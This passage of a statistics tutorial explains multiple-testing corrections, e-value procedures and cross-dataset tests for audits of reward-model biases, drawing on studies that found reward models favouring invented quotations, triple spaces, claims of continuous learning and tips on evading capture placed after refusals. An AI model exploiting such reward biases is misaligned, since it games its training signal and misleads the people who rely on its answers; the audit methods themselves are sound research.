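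**Benjamini–Hochberg** finds the largest k for which the kth smallest of the m p-values is at most kα/m, then rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. It controls the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or have a particular form of positive dependence. One-sided tests meet this second condition if their test statistics are roughly normal and have no negative correlations.

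**Benjamini–Yekutieli** works the same way but divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. It controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the tests. The divisor is 2.9 for ten tests and 7.7 for 1,300.

The table applies all four at 0.05 to ten p-values, seven of which are below 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold |
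|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0120 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
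| 9 | 0.38 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| **Rejected** | | **2** | **3** | **5** | **2** |

Benjamini–Yekutieli rejects fewer hypotheses here than Holm, even though it controls a more lenient error rate, because its correction allows for forms of dependence between tests that may never occur.

Tests of several attributes on the same prompts are usually positively correlated. For example, if each rewritten answer is compared with the same original, originals that happened to score low would make every attribute look better. Tests can also be negatively correlated, for instance those for a formal tone and a casual one. Benjamini–Hochberg usually still works well when its assumptions are moderately violated, so most audits use it without the extra divisor. But correlation makes the share of false discoveries more variable, because one unlucky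 sample of prompts can produce many at once.

### Reward Auditor's weights

Benjamini–Hochberg is stricter than it needs to be when many of the null hypotheses are false. With independent tests, its actual false discovery rate is at most α times the share of true nulls, so if half the nulls are true, a target of 5% gives about 2.5%. Zang and colleagues try to recover this lost power with what they call a group-aware version. They give each hypothesis i a weight wᵢ, the estimated probability that its null is true, and replace the threshold kα/L for L tests with

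kα/(L wᵢ).

The procedure uses the largest k for which at least k p-values meet their own thresholds. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary procedure. A weight of 0.5 doubles a hypothesis's threshold. The five changes to prompts form one group and the five changes to answers form the other. The two groups may differ in how many real effects they contain.

The procedure has the same form as a method by Li and Barber (2019), which Zang and colleagues cite. That method estimates the weights from the p-values themselves. A true null is about equally likely to give a p-value above or below 0.5, while a real effect rarely gives one above 0.5. If one p-value in a group of five is above 0.5, about two of the five nulls are probably true, and the weight is about 0.4. An estimate from five p-values is very noisy. Using the same p-values to set the thresholds and to test against them can also push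 the false discovery rate above α, and Li and Barber's guarantee allows for this.

The weights seem to have made little difference to the published Chat results. As shown earlier, applying the ordinary procedure to each model's ten tests reproduces the stars for 25 of the 26 models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 is a useful check because all ten of its effects are positive. Its p-values should therefore all be below 0.5, which suggests that few of the nulls are true. Four of its effects, from 0.174 to 0.192, have approximate p-values between 0.015 and 0.025. All four would have been significant if the weights for both groups had been 0.79 or lower, but none has a star.

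### Which tests belong together

All of these procedures control an error rate over a family of tests. The investigator chooses the family, and that choice can change which results are significant. Zang and colleagues evidently corrected within each model. Pooling all 260 Chat tests into one family, with approximate p-values recomputed from the published effect sizes, would give 101 significant results instead of 107. Nine results would lose significance, including four for Qwen3-8B that already looked suspect, and three would gain it. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, one of four models with no significant falls in confidence, would have two, because pooling adds many small p-values to its family and so makes the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold more lenient.

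A researcher can therefore loosen the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold by adding obvious results. Suppose the ten p-values in the table came from new attributes, and the researcher added ten well-known biases, all with tiny p-values. Benjamini–Hochberg would then reject six of the original ten hypotheses instead of five, while Bonferroni would reject one instead of two.

The best argument for correcting **per model** is that a developer choosing a reward model cares about the errors in that model's report, regardless of how many other models the paper tests. The drawback is that false positives accumulate across the reports. With 26 models, no real effects and a 5% family-wise error rate for each model, the chance that at least one model appears biased is 74% if the models' results are independent.

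Correcting per dataset suits claims about one kind of prompt, such as the claim that a reward model favours lists in how-to guides. If a paper tests 20 topics and reports the most striking result in its abstract, all 20 tests belong in the same family for correction, because any of them could have produced that result.

Correcting **per paper** covers every result the paper might highlight, but a paper is an arbitrary unit. Two researchers could run the same tests and get different corrected results because one split them across two papers. A paper can also mix tests that nobody would interpret together, such as checks on rewriting quality and tests for bias.

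A reasonable rule is to correct for every test that could have supported the claim, and to write down this family of tests before looking at the results. A claim that a particular reward model is sensitive to usernames therefore needs a different family from a claim that some of the 26 models are. Controlling the false discovery rate over a large family gives no guarantee for a subset chosen afterwards. Even if only 5% of an audit's discoveries are false, most of the few in its most surprising category could be false.

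### How strict to be

Strict control makes sense when each result will be used on its own. A guarantee about the average share of false positives in a list isn't much help if a developer will retrain a model because of a single reported bias, or if a paper will name a company's model as faulty. Wang and colleagues accepted that Bonferroni might be overly conservative because they considered it more important to eliminate false positives.

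Strict correction can miss real biases, but the number of prompts needed to keep the same power grows slowly with the number of tests. The opening section's example needed about 156 prompts for 80% power in a single test at 0.05. With Bonferroni, the same power takes about 500 prompts per attribute for 320 tests and about 580 for 1,300. That many prompts is affordable when a reward model only has to score short answers, but less so when every pair also needs a frontier judge, which was the main expense for Wang and colleagues.

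Controlling the false discovery rate suits screening, where somebody will check the results. If an audit lists 40 possible biases, checking two or three false ones wastes a little time, but a method that finds only 15 may miss serious faults in the model. Discoveries close to the threshold are more likely to be false than those far beyond it. Readers may overlook this difference if the list is labelled "5% false discovery rate" without individual p-values and effect sizes.

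Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, reject the usual framing. They argue that effects are rarely exactly zero, so the more serious errors are getting an effect's sign wrong or greatly exaggerating its size. Corrections such as Bonferroni widen the intervals but leave the exaggerated estimates where they are. A multilevel model instead estimates all the effects together and moves each one towards their common average, with noisier estimates moving further. In the simplest version,

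new estimate = μ + [τ²/(τ² + se²)] × (raw estimate − μ),

where μ is the average effect, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and se is the standard error of the raw estimate.

For example, suppose a researcher measures an attribute on 20 topics, with μ = 0.1, τ = 0.3 and a standard error of 0.4 for each topic. The largest raw estimate is 1.2 points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
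|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.2 | 0.42 to 1.98 |
| Bonferroni | 1.2 | −0.01 to 2.41 |
| Multilevel model | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.97 |

The multilevel model gives the most believable estimate here, because an effect of 1.2 would be far outside the range of the other topics' true effects. When true effects differ widely, the multilevel model barely changes the estimates. For example, the reward model's preference for triple spaces had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points across the 20 topics of Wang and colleagues, with standard errors of about 0.16. The same formula would lower the largest estimate only from 2.37 to about 2.35.

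The premise that effects are rarely zero is plausible for reward models, since almost any edit to the text changes the score slightly. But a one-sided null hypothesis, that the reward model doesn't favour the attribute, can still be true, and a researcher who rejects it in that case gets the sign of the effect wrong. The multilevel approach also depends on a model of how the true effects vary, and it gives no guarantee about the number of false claims if that model is wrong. For example, if 300 attributes have almost no effect and three have large ones, a normal distribution fits badly, and the model may shrink the estimates of the three large effects too much.

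A researcher using this approach still has to report failures and include every attribute from the search in the model. If a search covers 320 attributes and the researcher fits the model to only the ten best, μ and τ will describe those ten, and the estimates will hardly shrink.

### When two tests must both succeed

Wang and colleagues call an attribute a bias only if two tests are significant, one for the reward model and one for the judge. They don't need to correct for running two tests per attribute.

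If an attribute is not a bias by this definition, at least one of the two null hypotheses is true, either that the reward model doesn't favour the attribute or that the judge doesn't disfavour it. A false claim of bias requires both tests to reject. The test of a true null rejects with probability at most α, so the probability of a false claim is also at most α. This holds even if the tests are strongly dependent. The researcher can use the larger of the two p-values as the p-value for the attribute.

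If both nulls are true and the tests are independent, the probability of a false claim is only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the reward model has a strong preference and the judge is indifferent, that probability rises to the full 5%. Requiring both tests to be significant also lowers power. Two independent tests that each have 80% power will both detect a real effect only 64% of the time.

Reporting an attribute when either test is significant would require the correction, because the false-positive rate could reach 10%. Requiring both tests to be significant does not correct for the number of attributes, so a researcher who tests 17 attributes must still correct for 17 comparisons.

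### Selecting and testing on the same data

Corrections assume that the researcher knows how many tests there were. A search makes the tests hard to count, because it tries many attributes and keeps those that look best.

If a search tests 320 attributes that have no effect, and their estimates are independent, the largest estimate will typically be about 2.9 standard errors above zero. On its own, that estimate would give a p-value of about 0.002. The later rounds of the search by Wang and colleagues used 32 prompts each. If the differences in reward had a standard deviation of 2.4, the top attribute in such a round would appear to add about 1.2 points despite having no effect, which is about as large as the real preference for triple spaces on political questions.

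Dividing the significance threshold by 320 would correct for multiple testing if the 320 attributes had been fixed in advance. But when earlier results guide the search for new attributes, different results could have led to different attributes. If the new attributes are tested on the same prompts that led to them, 320 is therefore too small a divisor.

The simplest solution is to search for attributes on one set of prompts and test the finalists on another. An attribute without an effect that did well in the search by luck has only the ordinary chance of passing the test, so the correction needs to cover only the finalists. For ten finalists, Bonferroni requires an estimate about 2.6 standard errors above zero, compared with 3.6 for 320 attributes.

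The two sets must also be independent. For this reason, *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) keeps all answers to a prompt in the same set. If several prompts come from one invented scenario, it is safest to keep them all in the same set too.

### From 6,400 candidates to ten biases

Wang and colleagues used three separate sets of prompts for each topic, and the first set was for the search. Six open language models answered its prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. A language model then looked at several answers to the same prompt and described features that distinguished the high-scoring ones. The researchers reversed the scores shown to this model, so the high-scoring answers were presented as bad ones. They hoped this would lead it to features that people would dislike.

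Removing near-duplicates left up to 64 attributes per topic. In each of the search's five rounds, GPT-5 mini rewrote answers to 16 or 32 prompts to add each attribute, and the reward model and the judge evaluated the pairs. The search kept the candidates that best combined a high mean reward difference with a low judge win rate. From the second round on, a language model wrote four variations of each of the 16 survivors. With 64 original attributes and four rounds of 64 variations, the search covered up to 320 candidates per topic. Ten remained after the last round.

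The triple-space bias began in this process as the attribute "contains minor spelling or typographical errors", which came from a single answer with a typo. The reward model scored such errors lower, by 0.40 points, but the judge disfavored them so strongly that the attribute survived. The next version, repeated words, lowered the reward by 0.76. Extra spacing then raised it by 0.91, and triple spaces by 0.41. On the final test set, triple spaces raised the reward by about 1.2 on average, so in this case the small search batch had underestimated the effect.

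Wang and colleagues used the second set of prompts to validate the finalist attributes. They pooled results from three rewriters and ran one-sided t-tests for the reward model and the judge. An attribute passed if both p-values were below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction. Typically, zero to five attributes per topic passed. The researchers then removed duplicates and attributes they thought people wouldn't mind, which left 17 candidates from seven topics.

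The paper describes the Bonferroni factor at this stage as the number of attributes entering validation, which could mean the ten for one topic or the 200 for all 20 topics. To pass, an estimate has to be about 2.6 standard errors from its neutral value with a factor of ten, or about 3.5 with a factor of 200. The choice of factor affects how easily candidates reached the final stage, but it doesn't invalidate the final tests, which used new prompts.

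The third set was the test set. It had 240 prompts per topic and used a stricter threshold of 0.01. For each attribute, a partial conjunction test combined the p-values from the three rewriters to check for an effect with at least two of them. Thirteen candidates were significant for the reward model, 12 for the judge and 10 for both.

The correction is described inconsistently here too. According to the text, it was applied per prompt dataset, but according to the caption of the full results, every p-value was multiplied by 17. The reported results show that the factor was 17. For a "Notes:" section in the documentation of Python code, the second-strongest result among the rewriters was a mean difference of 0.56 with an interval of ±0.38, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.002. The partial conjunction test doubles this to about 0.004. Multiplying by 17 then gives about 0.07, close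 to the published 0.074, while multiplying by 2, the number of candidates for that topic, would give about 0.008.

Dividing the published p-values by 17 shows how much the choice matters:

| Correction at 0.01 | Significant for the reward model | Significant for the judge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, all 17 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Bonferroni, per topic | 15 | 12 | 10 |
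| Bonferroni, all 17 (published) | 13 | 12 | 10 |

The main result is the same with either family. Benjamini–Hochberg would add two attributes, the "Notes:" section and the long bullets for TikTok ideas.

The reward model's ten confirmed biases include preferences for invented quotations, triple spaces and claims by the assistant that it continuously learns from its conversations. The model also scored responses 2.5 to 3.2 points higher when they suggested a mental health professional to users who asked about conspiracy theories. When users asked for help with unethical behaviour, it favoured answers that described the mistakes that get people caught, even when the description came directly after a refusal.

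"Hope this helps!" passed validation, so its judge win rate there must have been significantly below 0.5. Its win rate on the test set was 0.50, which suggests that the validation result was a false positive. Pooling the three rewriters' nearly identical pairs may have contributed.

Testing on new prompts doesn't remove every kind of selection, however. The search used only GPT-5 mini as its rewriter, so it favoured attributes that earned high rewards when GPT-5 mini added them. GPT-5 mini was also one of the three rewriters used on the test set. Averaged over the 17 candidates, the mean reward difference on the test set was 2.0 points with GPT-5 mini, 1.3 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.8 with Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5 mini's edits may simply earn higher rewards in general, but a search that selected partly for peculiarities of those edits would also produce this pattern. A rewriter not used in the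 search gives a fairer estimate.

A confirmed attribute may also be only part of a broader bias. After finding the invented quotations, Wang and colleagues wrote a more general attribute by hand, the inclusion of specific but false details about the made-up event. They wrote it before seeing the test results, so the test set was still new data for this attribute. The mean reward difference was 2.52 points, about twice as large as for quotations, and the judge's win rate was 0.156.

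None of these corrections limits how many biases the search misses. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues added artificial preferences for three attributes to a reward model's scores and checked whether the first step proposed them. It proposed them most often when the sampled answers included a fair share both with and without the attribute. Rare attributes are therefore hard to find at first, though later rounds of variation may help. With the same total of 320 attributes, five rounds seemed to work better than three, and three better than one. However, the comparison used only one run of each, and only six topics produced any validated attributes. The 13 topics without a candidate may still contain biases.

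### Testing while the search continues

The procedures so far start only after the search is over. Pope and colleagues keep this order but automate both steps. They compare a language model before and after a change such as fine-tuning. For each group of related prompts, one language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two versions differ. Another then sees the hypothesis and a new answer, without knowing which version wrote it, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits each version. The researchers use a one-sided Mann–Whitney test to check whether the ratings tend to be higher for one version, and apply Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 within each dataset.

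The tests used 135 groups of prompts from one dataset. An average of 108 hypotheses passed for a model trained on another model's reasoning, and 41 passed for a model with edited knowledge. The p-value thresholds were therefore about 0.040 for the first model and 0.015 for the second.

When Pope and colleagues planted known personas in a model, almost every hypothesis passed (34.6 of 35 on average), but only about 65% of the groups produced one that described the planted persona. The others mostly described related traits that also helped to distinguish the versions. The correction limits false claims of a difference but can't guarantee that a hypothesis describes the source of that difference.

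If a search writes new hypotheses after seeing the results of earlier tests, the final number of tests is unknown when the first decisions are made. Online methods handle this by giving each test a share of an error budget. One of them, SAFFRON (Ramdas and colleagues, 2018), sets the level αⱼ of each test so that

[sum of αⱼ/(1 − λ) over tests with pⱼ > λ] / max(D, 1) ≤ α,

where D is the number of discoveries so far and λ is a fixed cut-off such as 0.5. Tests with p-values below λ cost nothing, since they are more likely to be real effects. With α = 0.05 and a level of 0.005 per test, five large p-values use up the initial budget, and a second discovery doubles it. SAFFRON controls the false discovery rate when the p-values are independent. Repeated tests on the same prompts don't satisfy this condition.

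Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, use e-values, which cope better with dependence. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against the null. One way to obtain it from a p-value is

e = κp^(κ − 1),

with κ fixed in advance between 0 and 1. For κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. E-values from successive batches of new data can be multiplied, so three such batches give 125, and the researcher can decide after each batch whether to continue.

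The e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg, called eBH, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least K/(αk), and rejects the hypotheses with the k largest e-values. Here K is the maximum number of hypotheses. eBH controls the false discovery rate under any dependence, but this reduces its power. With κ = 0.5, the basic version of eBH rejects none of the ten hypotheses in the table. The largest e-value is 25, and rejecting only one hypothesis would require an e-value of at least 200.

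K also has to be fixed beforehand, and setting it too high wastes power. Madras and colleagues propose a procedure called DISCO that instead uses the number of hypotheses actually tested, but it restricts the search. Before starting, the researcher sets a maximum e-value and a maximum number of rounds per hypothesis (50 and three in their main experiments). Once a hypothesis reaches either limit, testing of that hypothesis stops. In the main version, the component that chooses the next hypothesis receives only the broad range each e-value falls into, not the target model's answers, so it can't tailor its choices to details of the data.

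The guarantee before a run is

false discovery rate ≤ αE + KP,

where E is the largest average e-value for a true null that stays below the limit, and P is the probability that a true null reaches it. With typical settings and α = 0.05, the bound ranged from 0.046 to 0.11, and a researcher can lower α to bring it down to the target. A second guarantee uses the course of the actual run and is often tighter, but it holds only if no true null reached the limit. In the experiments, the estimated chance of a failure was about 3% on average. Both guarantees require new data in every round, and Madras and colleagues leave the reuse of data as an open problem.

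They tested DISCO on language and image models rather than reward models. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They retested every discovery with 100 new queries to estimate how many were false. Five search methods that relied on a language model's judgement, without statistical tests, had average false discovery rates of 27% to 93% on text tasks and 51% to 67% on image tasks. Adding eBH greatly reduced these rates but cut the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, DISCO made about seven true discoveries per run on both kinds of task, compared with just over four for a similar method that fixed K in advance. DISCO's estimated false discovery rate was 1% or less.

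A simpler method, which declared a discovery whenever an e-value passed 1/α without correcting for the number of hypotheses, did nearly as well in these experiments. It made about eight true discoveries on text tasks and six on image tasks, with a false discovery rate of about 1%. In simulations where real effects were rare, its false discovery rate exceeded the target. In the experiments, the language models evidently proposed many true hypotheses, which left fewer opportunities for false positives. A search for unknown biases in a reward model that developers have already cleaned up may be more like the simulations.

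## Showing that a bias holds across datasets

The corrections in the previous section are for researchers who make many separate claims. Researchers may also use many tests to support a single claim, such as that a reward model favours an attribute "across ten datasets". That claim could mean that the bias exists in at least one of the datasets, in at least a stated number of them, in all of them, or on average over datasets like these. Each meaning needs its own test, and the same data can support one but not another.

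Suppose a researcher has ten prompt datasets of 200 prompts each, and the reward differences within each dataset have a standard deviation of 1. The mean difference is 1.0 in one dataset and 0 in the other nine. Pooling all 2,000 prompts gives a mean of 0.1, a t of about 4.3 and a one-sided p-value of about 1 in 100,000. Averaging within each dataset first gives ten values, a single 1 and nine 0s. Their mean is also 0.1, but their standard error is 0.1, so t is 1.0 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.17.

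| Claim | Suitable test | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The bias exists in at least one of these datasets | combined p-value | overwhelming evidence |
| It exists in at least u of them | partial conjunction test | supported for u = 1 only |
| It exists in all of them | largest of the ten p-values | p = 0.5 |
| It exists on average over datasets like these | t-test or Wilcoxon test on dataset means, or random-effects meta-analysis | p = 0.17 (t-test) |

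The pooled test correctly shows that the average over these ten datasets is above zero, but it treats them as the only datasets of interest. Prompts from one dataset share that dataset's peculiarities, just as rows from one prompt share that prompt's, so the 2,000 total prompts are much weaker evidence about an eleventh dataset than they appear. Collecting more prompts from the same datasets would make the pooled test more misleading about new ones. With 2,000 prompts per dataset, the pooled t would rise to about 13.5, while the t for the dataset means would stay at 1.0.

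### Combining p-values

To show that the bias exists in at least one dataset, a researcher must reject the global null hypothesis that it exists in none. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of datasets, K. Two other methods use all the p-values.

**Fisher's method** adds up their logarithms:

X = −2 Σ ln pₖ.

If every null hypothesis is true and the datasets are independent, X has a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom.

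**Stouffer's method** converts each one-sided p-value to the corresponding number of standard errors, zₖ, and calculates

Z = Σ zₖ / √K,

which has a standard normal distribution under the same conditions.

For p-values of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.20, the Bonferroni method gives 0.003, Fisher's gives 0.00009 and Stouffer's gives 0.00007. The last two can differ sharply when datasets disagree. If one dataset has a one-sided p-value of 0.001 and another has 0.999, which indicates an equally strong bias in the opposite direction, Fisher's method gives 0.008 and Stouffer's gives 0.5. Fisher's result is correct evidence that the reward model favours the attribute in at least one dataset, but it doesn't show a general preference. Combining two-sided p-values is riskier still, because strong biases in opposite directions then both lower the combined p-value.

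A single strong result can make any of these methods reject the global null. Wang and Owen (2015) make this point about meta-analysis in general in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*. For example, Stouffer's method gives a Z of about 4.5 for the ten datasets above, close to the pooled t, even though nine of them show no bias.

### At least u datasets

*Screening for Partial Conjunction Hypotheses* (Benjamini and Heller, 2008) presents a test for the intermediate claim that an effect is present in at least u of K studies. The null hypothesis is that the effect is present in fewer than u. The researcher discards the u − 1 smallest p-values and applies one of the methods above to the rest.

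The test discards the u − 1 smallest p-values because, in the worst case under the null hypothesis, exactly u − 1 datasets have the bias. Their p-values could be arbitrarily small, so they can't count as evidence for another biased dataset. That evidence has to come from the remaining K − u + 1 p-values. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) gives an equivalent description, in which the researcher calculates a combined p-value for every possible group of K − u + 1 datasets and takes the largest. If every such group contains at least one biased dataset, at most K − u datasets can be unbiased, so at least u must be biased.

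With the Bonferroni method, the p-value is

(K − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎,

where p₍ᵤ₎ is the uth smallest p-value. The example of three p-values gives these results:

| Claim | Bonferroni | Fisher | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 3 | 0.003 | 0.00009 | 0.00007 |
| At least 2 of 3 | 0.008 | 0.0065 | 0.0068 |
| All 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

To test whether the bias holds in all three datasets, every method uses the largest p-value. This needs no correction for the number of datasets, for the same reason that Wang and colleagues needed none when they required both the reward model and the judge to pass. But power falls quickly as the number of datasets grows. If a bias exists in all of 20 datasets and each test has 80% power, all 20 tests will be significant only about 1% of the time. One non-significant result among 20 is therefore weak evidence that the bias has an exception.

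A researcher doesn't have to choose u in advance. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, used the test to count the datasets on which one language-processing system outperforms another. They tested u = 1, then u = 2, and so on, stopped at the first nonsignificant result, and reported the last u that passed. If the true number is k, the count can be too high only if the test for u = k + 1 wrongly rejects, which happens with probability at most α. Trying several values of u therefore needs no further correction.

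They compared this with the common practice of counting the datasets with p-values below 0.05. In 1,000 simulations of 100 independent datasets with no real differences, they report that this practice gave too high a count 96.3% of the time. That figure matches the probability of counting at least two datasets, while the probability of counting at least one is 99.4%. The partial conjunction counts were reported to be too high 0.1% of the time with Bonferroni and 2.1% with Fisher.

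Fisher's method can support a claim about more datasets than the individual p-values suggest. Dror and colleagues compared two parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence, on seven kinds of text. Only two of the seven p-values were below 0.05, but the other five lay between 0.08 and 0.17. The Bonferroni version supports a claim about one kind of text. Fisher's supports a claim about five, because five fairly small p-values are unlikely if most of the nulls are true, but it doesn't show which five. To identify the datasets, Dror and colleagues recommend Holm's procedure, which always identifies at least as many as the Bonferroni count.

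Fisher's method also requires independent datasets. When the simulated datasets included two groups with correlated results, Fisher's count was too high 23.4% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Bonferroni's. Dror and colleagues treat datasets as independent if they share no samples and neither is a transformation of the other. Two benchmarks with some prompts from the same source would fail this condition, as would a set of prompts and its translation.

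### Agreement between rewriters is a different claim

Wang and colleagues used the Bonferroni version with u = 2 and K = 3, where the three "studies" were rewriters rather than datasets. They allowed for one failure because one rewriter might have made a mistake. Bonferroni was a sound choice because the rewriters edited answers to the same prompts and their results were correlated.

Requiring all three rewriters would have been stricter. Going by the published intervals, the reward model's preference would remain significant at 0.01 for only six of the ten confirmed biases, including invented quotations and triple spaces. One of the other four was encouraging users who believe in a conspiracy theory to document their observations. This raised the reward by 1.73 points when GPT-5 mini made the edits and by 2.08 with Claude Haiku 4.5, but lowered it by 0.17 with Grok 4.1 Fast.

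Agreement between rewriters makes it more likely that the attribute itself changes the score, rather than a side effect of the editing, but it is not evidence about other kinds of prompts. All three rewriters worked on the same 240 prompts about politics, so the result for triple spaces applies only to that topic. On seven other topics, the preference is reversed.

To show that a bias holds across both rewriters and datasets, a researcher can apply the test twice. The first test gives each dataset a p-value for the bias appearing with at least two of three rewriters. The second test combines these p-values across datasets. With five datasets, the Bonferroni p-value for a bias in at least three of them is three times the third-smallest p-value. If both tests use Bonferroni, the result is valid under any dependence between the p-values. But a flaw shared by the rewriters could still produce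 the same false bias in every dataset.

This flexibility results in low power when a search covers many attributes. If an attribute has no effect with any of three independent rewriters, doubling the second-smallest p-value gives a result below 0.05 only about 0.2% of the time. Correcting for the number of attributes makes the test even stricter. In *A procedure for multiple testing of partial conjunction hypotheses*, Dickhaus, Heller and colleagues say the standard approach can be "extremely conservative". They suggest discarding the attributes with large partial conjunction p-values, adjusting the remaining p-values for this selection, and then correcting only for the number of attributes that remain.

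### Treating datasets as the observations

The partial conjunction test supports claims about the datasets a researcher has tested. To generalise to other datasets, the researcher has to treat each dataset as one observation. Demšar (2006) argued for this in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. Machine learning researchers often compare two classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) on a collection of datasets. The relevant variation is in the difference between the classifiers from one dataset to the next, so the sample size is the number of datasets, however many items each contains. This number is usually well below 30 and can be as small as five.

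Demšar advises against an ordinary t-test on the dataset results because differences in accuracy on easy and hard problems may not be comparable, the test needs roughly normal data when there are fewer than about 30 datasets, and one extreme dataset can dominate the result. He recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the datasets by the size of the difference and compares the rank sums for gains and losses. In his example, tuning one setting of a decision-tree program improved its results on ten of 14 datasets, worsened them on two and left two unchanged. The ranks summed to 93 for gains and 12 for losses, with the ranks of the unchanged datasets split evenly between the two. For 14 datasets, the result is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so he rejected the null hypothesis that tuning made no difference.

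The first objection is weaker for a test of one reward model, because the model's reward differences are in the same units for every dataset. Their average determines how much training on a mixture of those datasets would reward the attribute. The other two objections still apply, but the choice between the mean and the ranks again depends on whether large differences should count for more.

Wang and colleagues' results for triple spaces on 20 topics show how a test's result can depend on whether the observations are prompts or datasets, which here are topics. Based on the standard deviations recovered from their intervals, a pooled t-test on all 4,800 prompts would give a t of about 1.7 and a one-sided p-value just under 0.05. With topics as the observations, the p-value is 0.42 for the t-test, about 0.3 for the Wilcoxon test and 0.13 for the sign test, which counts 13 positive topics out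 of 20. There is therefore no good evidence that the reward model favours triple spaces on average across topics like these.

However, the partial conjunction count at the 0.01 level in each direction shows that the reward model favours them in at least ten of the 20 topics and penalises them in at least seven.

A test that treats each dataset as one observation needs enough datasets to reach significance. With K datasets, the smallest one-sided p-value possible in the Wilcoxon test is 1/2ᴷ, so four datasets cannot give a p-value below 0.05. Testing 17 attributes at the 0.01 level with a Bonferroni correction would require at least 11 datasets, even if every dataset showed the same bias.

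### Random effects and the next dataset

A **random-effects meta-analysis** estimates both the average bias and how much it varies between datasets. For dataset k, the observed mean difference is

dₖ = μ + uₖ + eₖ,

where μ is the average bias over all datasets of this kind, uₖ is the amount by which the true bias in dataset k departs from it, and eₖ is sampling error. The standard deviation of uₖ is τ, the same quantity as in the multilevel model of the previous section. If the datasets have similar standard errors, a simple estimate of τ² is the variance of the observed means minus the average squared standard error.

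To estimate μ, the researcher takes a weighted average of the dₖ, with weights

1/(τ² + sₖ²),

where sₖ is the standard error for dataset k. If τ is zero, precise datasets dominate. One with a standard error of 0.05 gets 16 times the weight of one with a standard error of 0.2. If τ is 0.5, it gets only about 1.15 times the weight, because knowing the bias in one dataset very precisely is of limited use when biases differ so much between datasets.

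The confidence interval for μ becomes narrower as the number of datasets grows. A **prediction interval** gives a likely range for the true bias in a new dataset:

μ̂ ± t √(τ² + SE²),

where μ̂ is the estimate of μ, SE is its standard error and t is the usual multiplier, about 2.1 for 20 datasets. The prediction interval can't become narrower than the variation between datasets allows.

Suppose a researcher measures bias toward an attribute on 20 datasets. The estimates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and each has a standard error of 0.1. The average bias is positive, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. But the 95% prediction interval for the bias in a new dataset runs from about −1.2 to 2.2. If the true biases follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of datasets like these would have a negative bias. A developer who read only the confidence interval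 might penalise the attribute everywhere, which would be the wrong correction for those datasets.

For triple spaces, τ is about 1.6 points. The confidence interval for the average runs from −0.7 to 0.8, and the prediction interval runs from −3.4 to 3.5. We would learn far more about a new topic by testing the attribute on it than from the other 20 results.

These intervals are unreliable with few datasets, since three or four means give only a rough idea of τ. The prediction interval also requires the uₖ to be approximately normal. In the opening example, where one dataset has a strong bias and nine have none, it would run from about −0.6 to 0.8, which describes neither group well. A researcher should plot the dataset means before relying on such an interval.

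Generalizing to "datasets like these" also assumes that the tested datasets are representative, although nobody draws prompt datasets at random from a list of all possible ones. Wang and colleagues wrote their 20 topics by hand, choosing some because they are common uses of language models and others because they might elicit interesting responses. The choice of topics can change the sign of the average effect. The average effect of triple spaces is −2.7 points for workplace emails, Python debugging and short scientific explanations, but +2.0 for conspiracy theories, machine consciousness and political opinions. If a developer knows how often users ask about each topic, weighting the average by those frequencies is more useful than weighting all topics equally.

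### Ranking several models

Researchers who test several reward models on several datasets may also want to know whether some favour an attribute more than others. Demšar recommends the **Friedman test**, which ranks the models within each dataset and compares their average ranks. For m models and K datasets, the statistic is

χ² = [12K/(m(m + 1))] × [Σ R̄ⱼ² − m(m + 1)²/4],

where R̄ⱼ is the average rank of model j. If the models don't differ, it has approximately a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Ranking reward models by their mean reward differences would be a mistake, because their scores are in different units. The share of pairs in which each model prefers the attribute is a better basis. A significant result shows only that the models differ, and all of them could still be biased in the same direction.

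The usual next step is a mean-rank test, which declares models A and B different if

|R̄_A − R̄_B| ≥ z* √(m(m + 1)/(6K)),

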